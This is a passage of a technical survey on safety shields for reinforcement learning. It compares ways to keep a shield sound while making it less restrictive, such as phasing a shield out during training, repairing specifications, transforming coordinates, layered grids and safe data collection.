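Carr and colleagues suggest that even an overly strict shield can be useful early in training. They switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell to zero. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six problems, with at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
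|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Active throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

With the gradual switch, the agents earned about as much reward as those that kept the shield, and they rarely violated safety. But once the shield is off, safety is no longer guaranteed. It depends only on what the agent has learned, and nothing limits how often the agent may fail in a situation it has not met before. Carr and colleagues recommend the approach for cases where a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

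They attribute the lasting benefit to the rewards the agent found while the shield was active. If the shield had made the goal unreachable, the agent would have found no rewards. It might still have learned to avoid danger, but it would have had to discover the task from scratch after the switch.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake, then tested the policies with and without a shield. The table shows how many games the more aggressive of their agents won.

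| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

An agent that trains under a shield never experiences the consequences of a blocked action, so it may still favor that action once the shield is removed. Penalizing blocked actions helped, but the agent still did worse than the one trained without a shield. Carr and colleagues probably got different results because their agents kept learning as the shield was phased out, whereas the Snake agents had no further training.

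In one of the Snake experiments, with a more cautious agent, a shield that blocked any action with more than a 1% risk led to slightly lower rewards in training than one with a 50% threshold. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a collision, which gave the opponent time to win.

### Repairing a shield's assumptions

Sometimes a shield obstructs the task because its model is wrong. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use a program to correct the model while the agent runs. Their shields use GR(1), a logical format that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the system must meet. These guarantees can include liveness, the requirement that something desirable keeps happening.

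One test problem is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no action to allow.

When the program detects such a violation, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. It then checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can't, the program works out how the environment could force the system to break them, and uses that counterexample to weaken the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

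The table shows results after methane and high water began to occur together. "Rules met" refers to the repaired specification.

| Controller | Average reward | Rules met |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

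The self-repairing shield restored compliance with little loss of reward compared with the fixed shield. An agent using the self-repairing shield earned much more reward than the fixed controller for the repaired specification, because the agent could choose among all the actions the rules allow.

The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. During evaluation, once the oxygen reached a certain level, it ran down twice as fast as the shield assumed. Agents under the original shield earned nothing and almost always failed. With the self-repairing shield, they always kept enough oxygen and earned 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for a shield that had the right specification from the start. With only five training runs each, that difference could be due to chance. To keep the submarine safe, the program dropped the requirement to reach some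 depths that had become unreachable.

This kind of repair would not help with a coarse grid. It starts when the environment does something the model rules out, but a sound coarse model includes everything the environment can do. The repair also only weakens assumptions, which adds behaviors to the model, but a coarse model already has too many and the designer would need to remove some. The useful part for a coarse shield is the check on whether the guarantees can still be met, because the designer can see from the counterexample what is blocking the task.

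### The missing experiment

No published study appears to coarsen a shield step by step and train an agent at each step until learning fails. Alshiekh and colleagues used precise abstractions in their grid worlds, and Brorholt and colleagues (2023) trained agents at only one granularity per problem.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) comes closest to testing how a coarse shield affects learning. It trained agents on four control problems with fine, intermediate and coarse abstractions. All three worked about equally well on the pendulum problem, but finer abstractions performed better on others. These abstractions changed what the agent could perceive but left all its actions available. A coarse shield instead removes actions from an agent that may see the state perfectly.

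The random walk would be an easy first test. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents on it at a granularity of 0.005, where an exactly computed shield allows every safe choice. At 0.025, such a shield still accepts the starting state but blocks an eighth of the safe choices, so training at both settings would show whether the blocked choices matter. But staying safe in this game means finishing on time, so any shield that accepts the starting state also keeps the goal reachable. The satellite task would better show when a safe agent can no longer reach its goal, because its destinations can appear in places that a coarse shield blocks.

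## Comparisons of ways to regain permissiveness

A designer has to know why a shield is empty before choosing a remedy. Better cells, coordinates or data can help if the model is too coarse, but if no controller can meet the requirement, every sound shield is empty, however fine the model.

### Diagnosing an empty shield

A designer can use the grid that failed to test whether a finer one could help. As in the volume comparison described earlier, the designer solves the safety game again and lets the controller make the opponent's choices too. For this test, the computation must start with every cell that is at least partly safe, not just the cells wholly inside the safe set. If the controller still loses from the initial state, and the model includes every real run, then no real run from that state stays safe and a finer grid won't help. If the controller wins only with this help, the cause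 of the original failure remains undetermined. This happens with the robot's 4-meter platform when it is modeled as a single cell.

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the requirement itself, without the grid. It treats the requirement as a set of rules for two players, an environment that sets some variables and a system that sets the others. If the environment can force the system to break a rule, the requirement is unrealizable and no shield exists for it. The paper's program looks for a short sequence of environment moves that demonstrates this.

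In one example, the environment sets a whole number x and the system sets a whole number y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be below x at the same step. The environment can set x to 1 and then to 2, which leaves the system no valid y at the second step because no whole number is strictly between 1 and 2.

To find a sequence of length k, the program asks whether

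∃x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀, …, yₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁),

where φᵢ stands for the rules at step i. In words, are there k environment moves that break a rule whatever the system does? Rodríguez and colleagues call such a sequence an unconditional explanation. In a conditional explanation, the environment may react to the system's earlier moves. Every unrealizable safety requirement has a conditional explanation of some length, but it may have no unconditional one.

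Unconditional and conditional explanations can point to different faults. In a test with a drone in wind, an unconditional explanation consisted of gusts that pushed the drone into an obstacle whatever it did, so the rules allowed wind that was too strong. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovered from a first gust, but a stronger gust then hit it from the opposite side. The rules therefore let the wind reverse from one step to the next, an unrealistic change that the designer could forbid.

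On 16 specifications based on industrial ones, the faster of two methods took 8 to 14 seconds to search for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching for conditional explanations of up to 10 steps took between 6 and 89 minutes. At 20 steps, half of these searches gave no answer.

If the program finds an explanation, smaller cells will not help, because the analysis uses no cells. If it finds none, the grid may be too coarse, or a longer explanation may exist. The result also depends on how the designer wrote the rules. In the whole-number example, y = 1.5 would satisfy both rules at every step. If the designer chose whole numbers only for convenience, the problem is the resolution of the actions, and the explanation would wrongly imply that the requirement is impossible to meet.

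### Changing the coordinates

Sometimes the cells have the wrong shape, as with the circling oscillator, whose shield was empty on a rectangular grid. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) keep the rectangular grid but apply it to transformed coordinates. The transformation f maps the original state space S to a new space T, and f⁻¹(t) is the set of states in S that f maps to a point t in T.

The designer knows how the system moves in S, not in T. To find where action a leads from t, the program therefore maps t back to S, applies the action there, and maps the results forward again:

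δ_T(t, a) = f( δ_S( f⁻¹(t), a ) ),

where δ_S and δ_T give the sets of possible next states in S and T. The same formula works for a whole cell. The program then solves the safety game on the cells of T as usual. At run time, the agent computes f(s) for its current state s and looks up the cell that contains it.

For the satellite, f gives the angle θ and the distance r from the center, and the inverse is f⁻¹(θ, r) = (r cos θ, r sin θ). For a ball of mass 1, f gives the energy E and the velocity v, from which the height is (E − ½v²)/g.

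The shield remains sound because s always belongs to f⁻¹(f(s)). Suppose f(s) lies in a safe cell and the agent takes an allowed action a that leads to s′. The program applied a to every state in f⁻¹(f(s)), including s, so f(s′) is in δ_T(f(s), a). The shield allows a only if all of δ_T(f(s), a) lies in safe cells. Therefore f(s′) lies in a safe cell, and the agent again has an allowed action.

The argument also requires every state that maps into a safe cell to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues state their theorem for any transformation f and start the computation with the cells inside f(φ), the image of the safe set φ. If f sends a safe and an unsafe state to the same point, these cells can include one that an unsafe state maps into.

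Suppose a designer describes the boat on the river only by its distance from the falls, in either direction, and the water below the falls is still. Boats half a kilometer above and below the falls then map to the same point, which belongs to f(φ) because the upper boat is safe. If the upper boat drifts 1 kilometer, it goes over the falls to the lower boat's position, but its distance from the falls is the same as before. With a cell from 0.25 to 0.75 kilometers, the shield would allow this drift. The program can avoid the error by starting only with cells C for which every state in f⁻¹(C) is safe. The error does not affect the paper's three shields because their transformations never merge two states.

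| System | Cells in original coordinates | Cells in new coordinates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 6.5 times |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 800 times |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 2.3 times |

The time needed to compute a shield fell from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds for the satellite, and from 0.51 to 0.24 seconds for the cart-pole. The ball's new shield took 1.3 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with 19 minutes, but in their 2023 paper that was the time for a grid of 3.6 million cells. The 0.02 grid took just over 2 minutes in that paper, so the speedup is probably closer to a factor of 100 than 1,000.

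The ball gains so much because its energy stays constant in free fall. The satellite's distance from the center also stays constant unless it steers, but several small obstacles are in its way. Each obstacle has a tail of states behind it from which flying straight ahead would cause a collision, and the grid needs small cells there in either set of coordinates.

The cell counts show how many fewer cells the new grids need for shields of roughly equal quality, which Brorholt and colleagues judged by eye. Two other results show regained actions more directly. The satellite's new grid restored most of the safe area around the central obstacle that the original grid had excluded. For the cart-pole, a grid of 400 cells gave an empty shield in the original coordinates and a usable one in the new coordinates. Agents trained under the transformed shields also had the best or tied-best returns on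 all three tasks.

### Finding coordinates from a failed shield

For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They derived the new coordinates from the 20-by-20 grid that had given the empty shield.

They stopped the computation after three rounds, before it had discarded everything. The remaining cells formed a sloping band in the plane of the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. A pole that leans to one side can be saved only if it is not falling further too fast, so the band runs from one corner toward the opposite one. At each angle they averaged the upper and lower edges of the band, and then fitted a curve to these midpoints:

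p(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.

The middle of the band is at about −0.6 radians per second at a lean of 0.1 radians, and at about −2.0 radians per second at a lean of 0.2 radians. The new coordinate, z = ω − p(θ), is the distance from the middle of the band, p(θ). Using it flattens the band so that its edges run roughly along the grid lines.

The final shield is safe whatever curve the designer fits to the three-round result, because the transformation is one-to-one for any curve and the soundness argument still holds. A poor fit can only make the shield less permissive. The designer has to judge how many rounds to run, since too few leave cells that show little more than the original safe set and too many leave no cells at all. Brorholt and colleagues plan to turn the procedure into a systematic method.

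Not every change of coordinates helps. When they described the ball by energy and height, which hides its direction, the shield came out empty.

### Small cells only where they matter

A designer without better coordinates can still avoid small cells everywhere. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids, or layers, over the same space. With three layers, the cells have widths η, 2η and 4η, and the control periods are τ, 2τ and 4τ. The longer periods matter because a system that moves only a short way may stay in the same large cell, and the model then cannot rule out that it stays there forever.

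For a safety requirement, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. On the coarsest layer, it finds the cells with an action that avoids the unsafe states for one period.
2. It does not discard the other cells yet. It moves to the middle layer, computes transitions only for the states in those cells, and keeps the smaller cells that have a safe action.
3. It does the same on the finest layer with whatever is left, and permanently discards the states that fail there too.
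4. It returns to the coarsest layer and counts the discarded states as unsafe. It stops when a round discards nothing.

The method is "lazy" because it never computes fine transitions for regions that large cells already handle. Suppose a square has 10,000 cells on the finest layer and a tenth of its area needs them. The algorithm then works with 625 large cells, 250 medium ones and 1,000 small ones, less than a fifth of the number in the full grid.

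*Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) compares a newer algorithm with an earlier one by the same group on a system that circles among obstacles. The earlier algorithm finished the coarsest layer before moving to the next, so a large cell survived only if the system could stay safe using large cells alone. The newer one allows a large cell to lead to small cells that have survived. The earlier controller used the largest cells in only a small region, while the newer one used them almost everywhere except near obstacles and the edge of the safe set. The newer algorithm was twice as fast, but because both methods are layered, this figure does not measure the time saved over a uniform grid.

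The guarantee covers only the end of each control period, as is common for such methods, and Hsu and colleagues leave the conditions for safety between these times to other work. They also prove completeness relative to the finest layer, so adding layers of larger cells is not meant to recover states lost there. Adding them makes it practical to use smaller cells in the finest layer.

Other methods begin with one grid and refine it where the computation fails. Hsu and colleagues describe one by Nilsson and colleagues that splits the neighboring cells the system can reach from a candidate cell with a given input. Its safety computation has the same weakness as the earlier layered algorithm. A method by Meyer and colleagues plans a path with a simplified model and refines the cells along it. Hsu and colleagues point out that the simplified model ignores the real dynamics, so the refinement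 may not lead quickly to a solution. Li and Liu's bisection, described earlier, also belongs to this group.

These methods look for at least one safe action in every state, which is enough for a controller but not for a permissive shield. On the robot's platform, a single 4-meter cell has no safe action, so a program that splits only such cells divides it into two 2-meter cells. Each of these has one safe action, so the program stops. The resulting shield allows 50% of all position-action pairs, although 75% are safe. If the program also split cells where an action is unsafe from only some positions, one more round would produce four 1-meter cells, and the shield would allow every safe action.

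The layered algorithm would stop early on the platform for the same reason. An agent in a large cell must also hold each action for the longer period. A designer could restore some freedom by computing the finest transitions throughout the finished safe region and allowing every action that leads back into it, but this would use up much of the computation that layers save. Corsi and colleagues built their shields from the same kind of abstraction but with uniform grids, so they did not test how layers affect permissiveness.

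### Collecting data where it helps

If the model's bounds come from data, more samples can narrow them, but the agent has to collect these samples safely. The adaptive shield described earlier let the agent ignore it on 5% of steps when exploring. *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, 2022) instead uses only actions that its model already shows to be safe.

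In the simulation, a robot must cross a 5-by-5 area, divided into 25 regions, to reach a goal without entering a hazard. The slope of the ground pushes it off course by an unknown amount that depends on its position, and random noise shifts it by up to a further 0.2 in each direction. A Gaussian process estimates the effect of the slope and bounds the error of its estimate. The program turns these bounds into an interval MDP.

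The program then repeatedly removes every action that might lead to a failure state, and every state left without an action, until nothing changes. The remaining actions are in effect a shield. The program looks for sets of regions in which the robot can circulate forever using only these actions. It gives priority to sets that the robot is certain to reach, and picks the one whose regions have the highest total covariance with the goal, a measure of how much samples there would reveal about the slope at the goal. The robot circulates for 250 steps and samples at each one. The program then updates its estimate and starts again.

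At first the robot could safely use only the two leftmost columns. As the bounds tightened, more regions and actions became available, until the program could guarantee that the robot would reach the goal. On average over 10 runs, this took 15 iterations (3,750 samples) and 1 minute 14 seconds of computing.

The robot aims each action at the center of a neighboring region, 0.5 from the region's edges. With noise of up to 0.2, it is sure to land in that region once the error in the slope estimate is below 0.3. Before any data is collected, the bound on that error is 0.9, so even a careful move might end in the wrong region.

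More data works well here because the robot's position within a region does not widen the bounds. The controller measures the exact position and corrects for it, so a move toward a region's center ends in the same place from anywhere in the starting region, apart from noise and estimation error. In a system that cannot steer freely in every direction, the grid would also widen the bounds, and no number of samples would remove that extra width.

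In each iteration, the method computes the probability of success under the worst and best values in the intervals. If even the best case falls short of the target, more data cannot help, and the method reports that no suitable policy exists. If only the worst case falls short, it collects more samples, up to a limit on the number of iterations.

Corsi and colleagues deal with another kind of missing data, obstacles that a robot has not yet seen. Their shield treats all space outside the robot's view as unsafe and permits more actions as the robot sees that the space is free. It adapts by combining shields computed in advance for the individual safety rules, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step. But it cannot recover actions that the grid itself has removed.

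### Shields without a grid

Some methods reason about real numbers directly. Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) build shields for rules about numbers by replacing each comparison, such as y > 9, with a true-or-false variable. They add a formula that specifies which combinations of these variables the system can bring about after each kind of input. Standard software can then solve the resulting finite game. When the shield has to correct an action, a logical solver finds numbers that match the chosen combination.

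This is still an abstraction, but its boundaries are exactly those the rules require. Simplifying it can make it too coarse. In one example with whole numbers, an input x below 10 requires the output y to be above 9 at the next step, and an input of at least 10 requires y to be at most x immediately. To save time, the program can treat every input below 10 as 9, the value that leaves the fewest combinations. If x is 9, every y is either above 9 or at most x. If x is 0, an output of 2 is neither, so the simplified shield has no matching combination for it and may replace it with −1. The full abstraction would allow 2, which breaks no rule at that step.

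Finding a replacement took 0.16 milliseconds on average across 13 specifications, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method. The approach requires a type of arithmetic for which a program can always decide certain formulas, such as linear arithmetic on whole numbers or nonlinear arithmetic on real numbers.

Dynamics are harder to handle because the problem becomes undecidable in general if a rule can refer to the exact previous value of a variable. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for robots whose next position follows directly from the current position and action. Before deployment, its program checks that the shield will have a safe action in every situation the specification covers.

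The rules can be too strict even without a grid. In a navigation task, one rule forbids the robot from turning right, even slightly, if any distance sensor reads below its threshold. Kim and colleagues computed the thresholds for the sharpest possible turn, so the rule also blocks gentle turns that would be safe.

A second rule, meant to keep the robot from going in circles, reintroduces a grid. The shield records the robot's recent positions and actions and forbids it to repeat an action in the same grid cell. The table shows in how many of 500 test episodes the shield ran out of allowed actions.

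| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With only three action cells, each remembered action can block a third of the robot's choices in that place. More cells reduced the failures to zero in these tests, but the check before deployment still rejected the setting with 30 cells and 100 remembered steps. In principle, a robot could try all 30 kinds of action in one place while all of them are still in the shield's memory, a possibility that 500 episodes without a failure did not reveal.

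The same experiments show that performance can improve even when the shield permits no additional actions. After Kim and colleagues removed a trained agent's distance sensors, it reached its goal in 22% of runs and collided in 78%. With the collision rules, success rose to 40%, but the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. The rule against repetition raised success to 47%. When the shield also chose the safe action closest to the agent's own choice, success reached 69%, although the rules allowed the same actions as before. About 1% of runs ended in a collision under the last two settings, because the sensors did not detect every obstacle.

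This kind of shield needs an accurate model of the motion that matters for safety. Kim and colleagues list the time it takes to find a safe replacement as an open problem. A robot or vehicle with momentum would need rules that look several steps ahead, and the number and complexity of the rules grow quickly.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids finite abstractions, which it argues are usually either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyze. It also notes that tools for building them often take hours even with four variables. Its method constructs a simple control program and an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves under that program. A formula describes the whole set, so the method doesn't need to divide the state space into cells. The shield lets the learned controller act as long as the system stays in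 the set, and otherwise uses the program.

The method handles more variables by considering only states that the learned controller's actions would reach. The shield may therefore exclude other safe states, which might make it restrictive for a controller that behaves differently. A grid shield covers the whole space but quickly requires too many computing resources as variables are added.

### Compressing a finished shield

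Storing a fine shield as a decision tree saves memory but regains no actions. The tree tests conditions such as "velocity is below 3", and each leaf holds a set of allowed actions. Brorholt and colleagues reduced the satellite's 176,400 cells to a tree with 4,913 nodes, and the ball's 520,000 cells to one with 940. In the new coordinates, the satellite's tree had 544 nodes and the ball's had 49.

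CAAP, the UPPAAL COSHY algorithm described earlier, merges cells by growing rectangular regions. Brorholt and colleagues let a region expand only if all cells in the expanded region allow the same actions and it would not overlap a finished region or cut another region in two.

Compression can still help indirectly. If limited memory on a small device forces the designer to use a coarse grid, storing the shield as a tree can make a finer one fit. However, the designer must first compute the finer shield, which for systems with many variables is usually harder than fitting it in memory.

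### Matching the remedy to the cause

The published gains are in different units, including cells, seconds, samples and success rates, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. Comparing what each remedy requires and where it stops working is more useful.

| Remedy | What the designer needs to know | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting every cell | The system's dynamics | With exact transitions, no allowed action is lost | Many variables, or too little margin for error |
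| New coordinates | A transformation that suits the motion, and how to reverse it | Soundness, if no safe and unsafe states merge | No suitable transformation, or one that hides a needed distinction |
| Layered grids | Dynamics, cell widths and control periods | Soundness at the ends of periods, and completeness relative to the finest layer | Small cells needed almost everywhere; may miss extra safe actions |
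| Splitting failed cells | Dynamics and a rule for choosing cells | Soundness, if every transition is included | May split every cell, or stop once each cell has one action |
| Safe sampling | Part of the dynamics, and valid error bounds | Safety while sampling, with high confidence | The grid causes the wide bounds, or no safe cycle is informative |
| Logical solvers | Exact rules and predictable motion | A safe action in every situation the rules cover | Undecidable rules, complex dynamics or tight time limits |
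| Inductive invariant | Dynamics and a form for the control program | Safety within the invariant | May exclude safe states that the controller did not try to visit |
| Decision tree | The finished shield | The same allowed actions | Regains no actions |

Brorholt and colleagues suggest combining remedies by using layered grids and lazily computed transitions in transformed coordinates. For the satellite, polar coordinates would keep the large cells aligned with its orbit, and designers could limit the small cells to the tails behind the obstacles.
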